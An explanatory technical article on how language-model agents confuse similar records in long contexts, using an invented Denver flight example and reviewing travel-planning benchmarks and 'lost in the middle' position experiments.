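# How language-model agents mix up similar records in long contexts, and the "lost in the middle" effect

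## What an agent reads, and what counts as a mixed-up detail

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a flight search, reading the results, and then answering or acting. Many tools return records, which are single entries in a data source, such as one flight with its number, date, times and price. Records from the same search look much alike, and agents sometimes give one record a detail that belongs to another, so the finished plan contradicts the data it is based on.

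Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, called this error "information confusion" and suspected that it came from the "lost in the middle" effect, a loss of accuracy when the needed information is in the middle of a long text rather than near its start or end. The error could also arise because the records resemble each other and often have a lot of other text around them.

### How an agent comes to write a plan

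*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, combines standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a tool call or a final answer to the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. Each new text begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a flight list from the first search is still there when the model writes its plan, with everything fetched since then below it. If the text grows too long, however, the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

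Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that an English token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A flight number such as F2113 might split into F, 211 and 3, and the model writes it one piece at a time. The model's context is all the tokens it can draw on at that moment: the instructions, the request, every tool result, and the part of the answer it has already written. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares the context to a working memory, separate from the data the model learned from in training, and gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's recent models. That is about 750,000 English words by OpenAI's estimate.

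Attention connects parts of the context by giving every earlier token a weight each time the model computes the next token. To produce the right flight number after the words "return flight" in a plan, the model needs to give more weight to the tokens of the right record than to those of neighbouring records. The model reads the records as a sequence of tokens, not as a table with a row for each flight, so it has to use clues such as brackets, field names and word order to link a flight's number to its date or price. Researchers call that link binding.

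Real tool output makes this harder than a tidy list would. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) shows part of a flight record in JSON, a common format that puts a field name before each value. The journey runs from Munich to Stockholm via Helsinki. The record uses the same field name for the arrival airport of the whole journey (Stockholm, at 23:50) and that of the first leg (Helsinki, at 22:10), so even one journey's record has two candidates for "arrival airport".

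### A cheap flight that does not exist

In an invented example, a user wants the cheapest round trip from Denver to Austin, for no more than $200. The agent searches in both directions, and its context now holds six records.

| Flight | Route | Price |
|---|---|---|
| F2101 | Denver to Austin | $142 |
| F2107 | Denver to Austin | $118 |
| F2113 | Denver to Austin | $96 |
| F2204 | Austin to Denver | $131 |
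| F2210 | Austin to Denver | $109 |
| F2216 | Austin to Denver | $124 |

The cheapest pair, F2113 and F2210, costs $205, which is over the limit, so the correct answer is that no round trip fits the budget. Suppose the agent instead writes F2113 for both legs and gives a total of $192. F2113 doesn't fly from Austin to Denver, but the plan looks fine because the flight number and price are real and the total is $8 under budget.

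The Denver plan's sum is also correct, so adding up its items won't reveal the mistake, as it would with bad arithmetic. *TravelEval* (2026), a benchmark for travel-planning agents, includes an example of bad arithmetic in a plan from a Gemini model. That plan gave a total of 2,930 RMB against a budget of 3,000, but its items added up to 5,420.

### Tracing a detail back to its record

Comparing the plan with the records does catch the error. For each detail in the plan, a checker notes which record the plan attaches it to, then looks for the detail in the context as it stood when the model wrote the answer. For the return leg, the plan gives the number F2113 and the price $96. Both are in the context, but they belong to a flight from Denver to Austin. The context also contains F2210, the record the plan should have used, so this error counts as information confusion.

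If the plan instead gave the return flight as F2231 at $89, that would be fabrication, because neither detail appears in the six records or the request. Rules against hallucination (model output that departs from the facts or from the model's input) often target this kind of error. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, flags facts and numbers that appear in no tool response, user utterance or instruction. *Agent-Diff* (2026), which tests agents on business software, has a label for invented IDs, names and timestamps with no basis in the trace, the log of the agent's steps. Read literally and on its own, neither rule would catch the reused F2113, because that number does appear in a tool result. A grader would have to mark it under another category, such as *Agent-Diff*'s separate group of reasoning errors, which includes memory problems.

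The agent may also never have searched for return flights. The context then holds three records, and the model has to fill in the return leg without a record for it. According to Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a model's answers come either from its context or from what training left in its parameters, and incorrect output is usually a side effect of missing, incorrect or low-quality context. Without any return flights to read, the model might invent a flight number. It might also reuse F2113, and the plan would then be identical to one in which the agent had mixed up two records. Only the context shows which error occurred, so tracing it has to start with whether the right record was there, before turning to where the wrong detail came from.

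Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, apply a similar logic to whole runs of an agent. They attribute an error to the earliest step whose correction would have fixed the final answer. When the agent never fetched the flights, that step is the missing search, which they label "Missing Tool". In information confusion, both searches succeeded and the agent made the error when writing the plan. This distinction matters for what follows because a record's position in the context can't explain its loss if it was never there.

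A misplaced value can't always be traced to its source. If two flights both cost $109, a misplaced $109 could come from either, and a made-up price can match a real one by chance. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Values, Wrong Places*, avoided this problem by generating test data in which no two records shared a content value. They gave models flat lists of records, such as students with a school, a class and a grade, and had them rewrite each list as nested JSON. A misplaced value counted as traceable only if it had one possible source, kept its field name and appeared once in the output. In four sets of these tests, they could trace 80.8% of the misplaced values, and 98.6% of those had moved together with the rest of their record. The Denver plan looks similar, since the flight number and price both appear on the return leg, but this rule would leave it unclassified because F2113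 appears twice in the plan.

Some mix-ups start with an ambiguous request. Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, studied agents that pick the right tool but act on the wrong person, document or account, as can happen when a user writes "email Alex" and has more than one Alex among their contacts. Over 60 tasks and five models, agents that acted without checking hit the wrong target in 24 to 26% of runs and never chose the wrong tool. Many of those requests fit several candidates, so the agent can ask the user which one they mean. An agent can also pick the wrong item when only one fits the request, as with "the cheapest return flight", and then it has nothing to ask the user. The two kinds of error are similar when records are near-duplicates, which Babu and Indukuri include in their list of failure types.

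### Where published classifications put the error

Two classifications of agent hallucination from 2025 cover information confusion without giving it a separate category. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinated actions by whether they are unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history, or the agent's current observation of its environment. A tool output counts as a current observation when it has just come in, and as history later. Misreading a list of return flights therefore falls under observation if the agent has just run the search, and arguably under history if it has since looked up hotels. This boundary is awkward for information confusion because distance from the record is one of the suspected causes.

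They also separate hallucinated actions, which follow from fabricated or misperceived context, from actions that are wrong for other reasons, such as poor planning or ignorance of the software. Putting F2113 on the return leg would count as hallucinated. But they left out a closely related error, so their benchmark gives little idea of how often agents mix up similar items. In their example, an agent clicks on "339" when the button's ID is "a339", possibly because most IDs on the page were plain numbers. They considered such cases ambiguous and easy for other models.

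The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors by the stage at which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization, or communication between agents. The Denver case fits best under memorization, specifically memory retrieval. The survey's example of a retrieval error is nearly the same, with meetings in place of flights. The agent's memory holds a project meeting at 10 a.m. today and a customer meeting at 1 p.m. tomorrow, and the agent treats both as tomorrow's. However, the survey uses "memory" to mean a store that the agent writes to and searches, whereas the six flights are in the context itself. And if the agent passed F2113 to a booking tool as the return flight, the same mistake would count as an execution error, because the survey puts tool calls with incorrect parameters in that category.

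*AgentHallu*, the newer scheme, has 14 subcategories, and at least two of them could cover this error: misrepresenting the context in a summary, and drawing an incorrect factual inference from it. Even people trained on the scheme initially agreed on the category in only 82% of cases. A benchmark's count of "retrieval" or "reasoning" hallucinations is therefore a poor guide to how often information confusion occurs.

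### Three candidate causes

Tracing a detail shows which record it came from, but not why the model used that record. There are three main possible causes.

The record's position could cause the mix-up. The agent looks up hotels and restaurants after the flights, so the F2210 record ends up deep inside the context. When the model reaches the return leg, it may give that record too little weight and instead repeat F2113, which it wrote a line earlier as the outbound flight. If so, moving the F2210 record to the start or end of the context should fix the plan, even with every other word unchanged.

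An agent can mix up similar records even in a short context. All six records have the same fields, the same two cities and a number that begins with F2. F2113 and F2210 are each the cheapest flight on their list, but F2113 is the better match for the word "cheapest". A distractor is text that does not answer the question, and a hard distractor closely resembles the text that does. Interference is the loss of accuracy caused by competition from such similar text, apart from any effect of length. If interference explains the mix-up, moving F2210 would not help much, but replacing the other flights with unrelated text of the same length would.

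Another possible cause is the length of the context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses the term "context rot" for a decline in accurate recall as the number of tokens grows, and gives two reasons for it. Attention relates every token to every other, so a context ten times as long has about a hundred times as many pairs to cover, and models typically see more short texts than long ones in training. If length is the cause, the faulty plan should still appear when the context holds only F2113, F2210 and several hundred pages of museum opening hours. Length explains why the model misses F2210 better than it explains why the model picks F2113 instead, so one of the other two explanations may well be needed too.

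In ordinary use, the three possible causes occur together. A search that returns sixty flights instead of six makes the context longer, adds similar records and pushes most records away from both ends. The list-rewriting task of Zhang and colleagues doesn't separate the causes either. With 16 records per list, the smaller models put nearly every value they kept in the right place. With 32, they still kept more than 91% of the values but placed only 74 to 83% correctly, though some of the loss came from faulty nesting rather than swapped records. This result is consistent with any of the three causes.

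The researchers then changed only the identifiers, which normally recurred, as when several schools each have a Class 1. Once every identifier was unique, Qwen3.5-9B filed 8 records in the wrong group instead of 111, and Ministral 3 8B filed 36 instead of 91. This points to similarity as a cause of the misfiling. Position affected omissions: the models left out records in the first fifth of the list about three to four times as often as records elsewhere. The "lost in the middle" effect would predict the reverse, since records near the start of the context should be safe. Whether two records were adjacent in the list made little difference to whether one replaced the other.

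These were small models, though, and larger models from the same families solved 20 and 23 of 24 lists on the standard version of the task. Copying a whole list also differs from picking two flights out of it.

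## Case studies from travel planning

The term "information confusion" comes from TravelPlanner, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) that Xie and colleagues released in February 2024. It consists of 1,225 travel requests, such as a three-day trip from Tulsa to Houston in March 2022 on a budget of $1,000. The agent must write a day-by-day plan with transport, meals, attractions and lodging. In one of two settings, the model receives every record it needs, so a wrong detail can't be due to a failed search.

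### The records and the two settings

The agent has six search tools, which cover cities, flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation. They draw on nearly four million records, 99% of them flights. Xie and colleagues took the flights from real data for March 2022 and set each price by multiplying the flight's distance by a random factor. They took restaurants and rooms from public datasets and assigned them to cities at random. As a result, a listing called "Affordable Spacious Refurbished Room in Bushwick!" is in Charlotte, although Bushwick is in Brooklyn. A model can't work out that room's city from its training and has to read it from the record. TravelPlanner is therefore a fairly clean test of copying from the context, though probably harder than planning a real trip.

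The trips last three, five or seven days and cover one, two or three cities. An easy request has only a budget, a medium one adds a requirement such as a type of cuisine, and a hard one has three requirements. Graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, and the researchers adjusted each budget to the cost of that plan. Every request therefore has at least one valid plan, but the budget leaves little room for a more expensive one.

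When the agent gathers its own data, it runs searches and saves the results to a notebook, and the planning step receives only the notebook's contents. In the other setting, the agent does no searching, because the researchers choose the cities in advance and put the records for them directly in the context. These records average about 10,000 tokens, according to a follow-up study by Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024), *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?* The flights are in plain-text tables, with the column names once at the top and a row of bare values for each flight. The text also includes a note when a route has no flight on a given day.

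### Checking a plan against the data

TravelPlanner's "Within Sandbox" test checks whether a plan matches the data in the sandbox, the closed set of databases behind the tools. Xie and colleagues treat anything in a plan that falls outside the sandbox as a hallucination. Their paper doesn't list the fields that the test compares, but a test can catch a real flight number on the wrong leg only if it compares the number with the route, because the number itself is in the sandbox.

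The budget test is less strict. It ignores any price in the plan, looks up each flight by its number alone and adds the price from the database. In the invented Denver example, it would charge $96 for F2113 twice, and the plan would pass with a total of $192. A fabricated flight number would match nothing and add nothing, so the plan would look even cheaper. Attaching another flight's price to F2210 would not change the result.

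The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, with these results on the 1,000 test requests:

| Test and setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within Sandbox, agent gathers the data | 37.4% | 31.2% | 33.9% |
| Within Sandbox, data supplied | 76.4% | 71.5% | 79.3% |
| All tests passed, agent gathers the data | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| All tests passed, data supplied | 8.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

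Across all difficulty levels, plans passed every test for 0.6% of requests when the agent gathered the data and 4.4% when the researchers supplied it.

Much of the difference on "Within Sandbox" probably comes from searches the agent never made or never saved. A three-day trip needs two flight searches, one in each direction, but GPT-4-Turbo saved an average of 0.7. For a seven-day trip, it saved an average of 0.8 out of four. The planning step therefore often had no return flight to read and had to leave the flight out or make one up. In one case, the agent kept searching for trips from Syracuse to Georgia in 2023, while the sandbox covers only 2022. After finding nothing, it wrote a plan with a fabricated flight number, F1234567, which closely resembles F0123456, the sample flight number in the benchmark's planning prompts.

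When GPT-4-Turbo was given the data, it still failed "Within Sandbox" on about 24% of the requests, with each difficulty level weighted by its number of requests. Missing searches can't explain these failures, so the model misused data it had, but the failure rate doesn't show how. A plan could fail because the model mixed up two records, made up a restaurant despite having a list of real ones, or garbled a name.

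Some of the failures may come from the scoring process rather than the planner. The plans are in ordinary prose, so GPT-4-Turbo first rewrites each one as JSON for the scoring script. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer travel benchmark, points out that the score therefore depends on this step. The step resembles the task in *Right Values, Wrong Places*, where smaller models put values under the wrong heading, so it could introduce a mix-up into a correct plan.

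Mismatched details also weren't the main reason plans failed. With the data supplied, GPT-4-Turbo kept within budget on only 25 to 37% of requests and met the minimum stay for its chosen rooms on 29 to 37%. A model that copied every detail correctly would still have failed most requests. Xie and colleagues broke these results down by number of requirements, not by trip length, so the results don't show whether plans matched the data less often when the context held records for three cities instead of one.

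### One flight number for both legs

Xie and colleagues read through failed plans to find out why agents went wrong when they had all the data. They noticed that agents tended to confuse one piece of information with another. In one published example, a GPT-4-Turbo agent gave the same flight number for the outbound and return flights, and although the number was real, the plan didn't match the sandbox.

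TravelPlanner suggests that agents "might be lost when faced with mass information" and links this to "Lost in the Middle", the effect named in 2023 experiments that moved the needed passage around the context. TravelPlanner didn't vary the position of information, so the example is no better evidence for a position effect than for the model confusing similar rows or repeating a number it had already written.

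They didn't count confusions either. The example shows that the error happens, but the error could account for most of the 24% of plans that failed "Within Sandbox" or for hardly any of them. That test might also have missed other confusions. For instance, if an agent took a restaurant from the wrong city's list, the plan could fail a separate test, "Within Current City", which 11 to 19% of plans with supplied data failed.

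The prompt adds another complication because its one worked example pairs a request with a plan for a different trip. The request is for seven people travelling from Roanoke to Illinois for a week without flying, but the plan is for a three-day trip from Ithaca to Charlotte by plane. The example is there to show the format, and the mismatch may have done no harm, but it is an odd example to give a model that has to keep each detail with the right trip.

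### How small error rates ruin a plan

 

The Charlotte plan contains 21 details that a model would have to copy from records: six for the flights (two numbers and four times), nine meals, four attractions and two nights' accommodation. Longer trips have more, so 30 is a reasonable round number. If a model copies each detail correctly with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, all 30 are right with probability *p*³⁰. If *p* is 0.99, 74% of plans would have no errors, and if *p* is 0.98, 55% would.

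Assuming that copying errors are independent is a strong assumption, and probably wrong. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, nearly all the misplaced values that the researchers could trace had moved with the rest of their record. Similarly, an agent that picks the wrong flight gets the flight number, departure time and arrival time wrong together. If the 30 details came in ten independent groups of three, each right or wrong as a whole, 90% of plans would be free of errors at an accuracy of 0.99, and 82% at 0.98.

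Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model copies every detail correctly for half of the requests and 98% of details correctly for the other half. Its average is still 99%, but 77% of its plans are free of errors instead of 74%. With 30 details per plan, a 99% average always puts the share of error-free plans between 70%, if no plan has more than one error, and 99%, if all the errors fall in the same few plans. The 74% for independent errors is near the bottom of that range.

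The same calculation can also estimate the accuracy of individual details from the accuracy of whole plans. If about 76% of GPT-4-Turbo's plans matched the data, and each had 30 independent details, the model got about 99.1% of the details right. If errors came in groups of three, the figure is about 97%. Either way, a model can copy nearly every detail correctly and still produce a plan with an error about a quarter of the time.

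### Shorter data and extra examples

Chen and colleagues tested whether the amount of text in the context mattered. They used only the setting with supplied data, with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, as the planner. Another model worked out the requirements of each request, and the researchers removed rows that didn't meet them, such as restaurants with the wrong cuisine. They also removed columns a planner doesn't need, such as phone numbers and websites. Together these cuts shortened the data by about 60%.

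They also varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. Their "hallucination rate" is the share of plans that name something not found in the supplied data. These are the averages of five runs on the test set:

| Supplied data | Worked examples | Hallucination rate | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 61.1% | 0.6% |
| Full | 1 | 59.4% | 1.2% |
| Shortened | 0 | 49.8% | 2.7% |
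| Shortened | 1 | 40.8% | 4.9% |
| Shortened | 2 | 44.3% | 6.5% |
| Shortened | 4 | 50.8% | 5.2% |
| Shortened | 5 | 53.1% | 5.6% |

Shortening the data clearly helped. Some of the rise in plans that passed every test was automatic, because a planner can't choose a restaurant with the wrong cuisine once that row is gone. The hallucination rate is better evidence, because an invented restaurant counts as a hallucination however many real ones are removed. But the cuts both removed similar records and shortened the text, so either change could explain the improvement.

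The results with worked examples suggest that length is not the only cause. Adding one example lengthened the context but lowered the hallucination rate on the shortened data by nine points. Adding more examples raised the rate again. Each example also adds hotels and restaurants from another trip, which a model could copy into its plan. Chen and colleagues would count a copied name as a hallucination because it isn't in the data supplied for the current trip. Under the definitions used here, it would be information confusion because the name is in the context but belongs to another trip.

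They suggest that attention becomes spread too thinly as the context grows, and cite earlier research on this. Their own experiment measured only the finished plans, so it can't confirm this explanation. It also didn't vary the position of any record.

### Feedback and training on faulty plans

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo revise plans using feedback. When the feedback came from the benchmark's rules, the first round improved 46% of the plans and made 1% worse. The share of plans that passed every test rose from 7.2% to 11.7%, and reached 13.9% after four rounds. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote the feedback itself, the first round improved 34% and made 25% worse, and after four rounds the share that passed was 6.7%, slightly below the original 7.2%. The model often missed faults and reported ones that weren't there.

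They then used the rules to train a smaller model, Llama-3-8B. They generated thousands of plans for the 45 training requests and used the rules to mark each plan as a success or failure on every test, including whether its information was within the sandbox. The model trained on the data, the request, the marks and the plan together, so its training included failed plans marked as failures. When it later wrote a new plan, the prompt contained a "success" mark for every test, to steer it towards plans like those that had passed.

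Before training, none of the model's plans passed every test. Ordinary training on the human-written plans raised that to 3.9%, and training with the marked plans raised it to 8.3%. Ordinary training used 45 examples and training with the marked plans used 14,800, so some of the gain may come from the larger number of plans rather than from the bad ones. Chen and colleagues also give no hallucination rate for the trained models, which could have improved on budgets and minimum stays while still mixing up as many details as before.

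### Newer models and benchmarks

In late 2025, *TravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported that planners that pass the constraints to a solver had quickly solved TravelPlanner. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) still quotes the benchmark's 0.6% success rate to show that long trips are hard for language models. That figure is a poor guide to how often a 2026 model confuses two flights. It comes from a 2023 model that had to gather its own data, and whose plans often failed because it skipped searches or went over budget.

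More recently, Qi and colleagues tested 15 agents on synthetic records for flights, hotels, attractions and car rentals in 375 cities, and scored the plans with fixed rules rather than a model judge. The best agent, running on GPT-5.6, produced a plan that passed every test on 46.2% of the 533 solvable requests. The median agent did so on 6.6%. These scores aren't comparable with TravelPlanner's, because the requests and tests are different.

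GPT-5.6 mostly failed on unstated needs, such as facilities for a disabled traveller. It met those needs on 46.3% of the requests where they applied, and passed every other test at least 86.7% of the time. Details that don't match the data can therefore explain only a small part of its failures. Qi and colleagues require every flight, hotel and attraction to correspond to a record, but a plan with F2113 on the return leg would meet that requirement.

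The benchmark also has 267 requests with no solution, which the agent has to refuse for the right reason. The Denver request is of this kind, since no round trip fits its budget. A mix-up is especially harmful here because it can make an impossible trip look affordable.

The scores in *TravelBench* are harder to relate to copying errors. It uses 1,103 requests based on real users' questions, and GPT-5.1 scored highest, with 68.89 out of 100. For the requests that can be solved, GPT-5.1 also judges the answers on broad qualities such as reasoning and how well they extract and summarise information. A mixed-up flight could lower the rating, but such errors aren't counted separately. Cheng and colleagues deduct points for tool calls only when they break the tool's format, for instance by leaving out a required value. A correctly formatted call with another flight's date would lose no points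 under that rule.

Other new benchmarks compare plans with the data more closely. *Trip+* (2026) gives agents and graders the same fixed set of records, which the graders use to check names, times, costs and whether the route is continuous. In *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), agents search 8,210 documents from travel sites and forums. A script then compares every flight number, departure time and hotel name in the plan with a database that the agents can't see. Numbers and times have to match exactly. A plan's "factual reliability" is the share of its details that are correct, and the tested models did poorly on it even when they nearly always returned a plan in the right format.

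This comes closest to a count of details that contradict the data, but it doesn't separate information confusion from fabrication. Xu and colleagues interpret wrong details as inventions from the model's training, but a wrong departure time could just as well come from the next train in the same timetable. Some of their documents are also deliberately out of date or contradict each other, so an agent can copy a page faithfully and still be marked wrong. To count confusions, a grader would have to trace each wrong detail back through the documents the agent opened.

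## Experiments that move the needed information

Moving a record while leaving the rest of the context unchanged directly tests the effect of position. *TravelPlanner* didn't include this test, but *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) had already reported it on two simpler tasks.

### Questions over 10 to 30 documents

The first task imitates a search engine that answers questions from the pages it finds. Liu and colleagues used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. They put that paragraph in a list of 10, 20 or 30 short passages. The others were distractors, which a search system had ranked as the most relevant passages without the answer. The researchers then moved the answer paragraph around the list and counted how often the model's reply contained a correct answer. These are the results with 20 passages, about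 3,000 tokens in all:

| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy forms a U when plotted against the position of the answer in the search results. The model answered 56.1% of the questions correctly without any search results, but only 53.8% when the answer was in the tenth passage. When it was given only the passage with the answer, it got 88.3% right.

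The U was much shallower for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, whose accuracy varied by less than five points. LongChat-13B did best when the needed information was at the start but recovered little when it was at the end. The smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, did better only at the end, while the 13- and 70-billion versions showed the full U. GPT-4, tested on 500 of the questions, was more accurate than the others but still did worst in the middle.

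In the same experiment, lengthening the list from 10 passages to 30 reduced the accuracy of the longer-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo most when the answer was near the middle, from 61.0% to 50.9%. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 73.4% when the answer came first, and rose from 62.5% to 63.7% when it came last.

The added passages also resembled the one containing the answer, so length may not be the only cause of the errors. When the researchers used random Wikipedia passages as distractors instead, every model did better, which suggests that similar passages made the task harder. Accuracy still dropped when the answer was in the middle, so the position effect didn't depend on similar passages.

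### Finding one pair among 300

The second task is closer to reading a flight table. The model reads a JSON list of paired long random identifiers and has to copy out exactly the partner of a given identifier. Every entry has the same format, so the model can find the right one only by its identifier. Liu and colleagues used lists of 75, 140 and 300 pairs. The longest was about 15,000 tokens, compared with an average of 10,000 for the data in TravelPlanner.

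Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length and position. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the right pair was in the middle, and with 300 pairs the long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position. With 140 pairs, LongChat-13B tended to write code to look up the value instead of giving it when the right pair came at the start.

In these tests, the identifier to look for came only after the list. When the researchers also put it before the list, every model became nearly perfect, but the same change barely helped with the document questions. An agent has only part of this information before it reads the records. The user's request for a cheap return flight comes before the search results, but the flight number doesn't, because the agent has to work out which flight is cheapest.

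Random identifiers also have very little in common, unlike the flights in the Denver example, so records are easier to tell apart in the lookup task than in a flight table. The results can't show how often models mix up records, because the researchers counted only whether the right value appeared. A wrong answer could have been information confusion or fabrication.

### A repeat with newer models

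Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document test with eight newer models. The smallest was Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, and the others included DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and GPT-5.2. They used 500 questions in each of four languages (English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish) and put the document containing the answer in first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last place.

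They summarised each model's results as a position gap, which is its accuracy at its best position minus its accuracy at its worst:

gap = max(*a*₁, …, *a*₅) − min(*a*₁, …, *a*₅)

Each *a* is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one at one of the five positions. By the same calculation, the 2023 results with 20 passages give a gap of 22.0 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 4.2 for Claude-1.3. These are the gaps for the newer models, without extended reasoning:

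| Model | English | Average of four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Larger models mostly had smaller gaps. DeepSeek-V4 was an exception, with an average gap no smaller than Qwen3-8B's, largely because of a 6.2-point gap in Arabic. Most models still did better with the document at the start or end than in the middle.

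Some of each gap is noise, because a gap can't be negative and random variation tends to make it larger. If a model's true accuracy were 70% at every position, and each of the five positions were tested with 500 different questions, its best and worst results would still differ by almost five points on average. Li and colleagues used the same questions at every position, which cancels out much of this variation. If results at any two positions had a correlation of 0.8, chance alone would produce an average gap of about two points. GPT-5.2's gap could therefore be mostly noise.

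The fall from 22 points to 2 also overstates the progress, because the newer test is easier. The 2023 distractors were the closest passages a search system could find, while Li and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same dataset as the questions. Still, Qwen3-1.7B had a much larger gap than the bigger models on the same documents, so the easier test doesn't explain all of the improvement.

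Training on longer texts may help reduce the "lost in the middle" effect. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), the model Hunyuan-A13B was least able to predict the right answer when the relevant fact lay 30 to 80% of the way through a text of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. More training on long texts reduced this weakness.

Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning at length before answering. Accuracy then varied less with position. To find out why, they examined 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 got right at more positions with thinking than without. These could include questions that it got wrong at every position without thinking. In 38.4% of the 65 cases, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in another 27.7% it had cited documents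 but missed the most relevant one. They couldn't explain the rest. Some of the benefit of thinking may therefore come from sorting out competing documents, which an agent also has to do with similar flights.

A model can have a small gap in accuracy between the ends and the middle of its context and still be inaccurate. For example, a model that swaps F2113 for F2210 equally often wherever the two records appear would have a gap of zero. Even a small gap could matter for a travel plan with 30 independent details. If a model's accuracy on each detail fell from 99% at the ends to 97% in the middle, the share of error-free plans would fall from 74% to 40%.

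### Longer contexts

Agents often accumulate far more text than twenty documents. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect depends on how much of the context window (the longest context a model accepts) the text fills. They asked six open models, with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, true-or-false questions about a short passage placed at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text. They varied the total length from 6% to 100% of the window.

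The U was clearest when the text filled no more than half of the window. Beyond that, accuracy for items at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up. In a nearly full window, accuracy rose the later the item appeared. *HELMET* (2024), a long-context benchmark, shows a similar pattern in tests of up to 128,000 tokens that included JSON lookups. Models generally did best when the needed item was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with it in the middle than at the start.

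TravelPlanner's 10,000 tokens of data would fill about 8% of GPT-4-Turbo's 128,000-token window. That is within the range where Veseli and colleagues found the U-shaped pattern in other models, so the TravelPlanner team's suspicion was reasonable. It's less clear what the finding means for a model with a million-token window, because the same data would fill only 1% of it, well below the smallest share Veseli and colleagues tested.

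Veseli and colleagues also paired each reasoning question with a simpler one that only asked the model to find a fact needed for the reasoning. For example, one question asked whether Samantha was younger than Julian, and its partner asked whether Julie was younger than Julian, which the passage stated outright. When a model got the simpler question right, it answered the reasoning question correctly 72 to 82% of the time, and position made much less difference. When it got the simpler question wrong, the figure was 35 to 52%, about what guessing would give. This suggests that position mainly affects whether a model finds a fact, rather than how it uses the fact.

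Some newer models seem to have overcome the problem for isolated facts, even in very long contexts. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, McKinnon (2025) added 20 invented snippets of dialogue at even intervals throughout the script of the sitcom *Friends*, such as Monica telling Phoebe that her favourite ice cream is honey lavender. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all 26 questions about the snippets correctly at each of seven context lengths, the longest of which filled 92% of its roughly million-token window.

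McKinnon notes that the snippets were unrelated and didn't compete or conflict with each other. Only one snippet gave Monica's favourite flavour, so the model didn't have to choose between candidates. The test would be more like a flight search if several hundred characters each had a favourite flavour and several were called Monica.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tests something closer to a table of records. Each question names a drug, a biological target and a laboratory test, and only one fact in the context matches all three. Anthropic's Claude showed no "lost in the middle" effect with its context window up to 97.5% full. The paper suggests that structured facts with unique identifiers may be much easier to find than passages on a topic. This result is more encouraging for an agent looking up the departure time of F2210 than for one looking for the cheapest flight home, because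 several records fit most of the latter description.

### Other tasks and real search results

The shape of the effect also depends on the task, according to the review of earlier work in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026). *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) tested 11 model configurations on prompts with 10 items (about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens) and found no drop in the middle, although the test had little power to detect a small one. An exploratory test with 30 items suggested that the problem appears in longer prompts.

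In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, models did worst on word and paragraph tasks when the target text was in the middle of the document. But when they had to fill in a missing sentence, most did best in the middle, probably because sentences there contain more specific facts, while those at the beginning and end tend to share a framing or summarising style that makes them easy to confuse. On this task, the benefit of distinctive text outweighed any harm from being in the middle.

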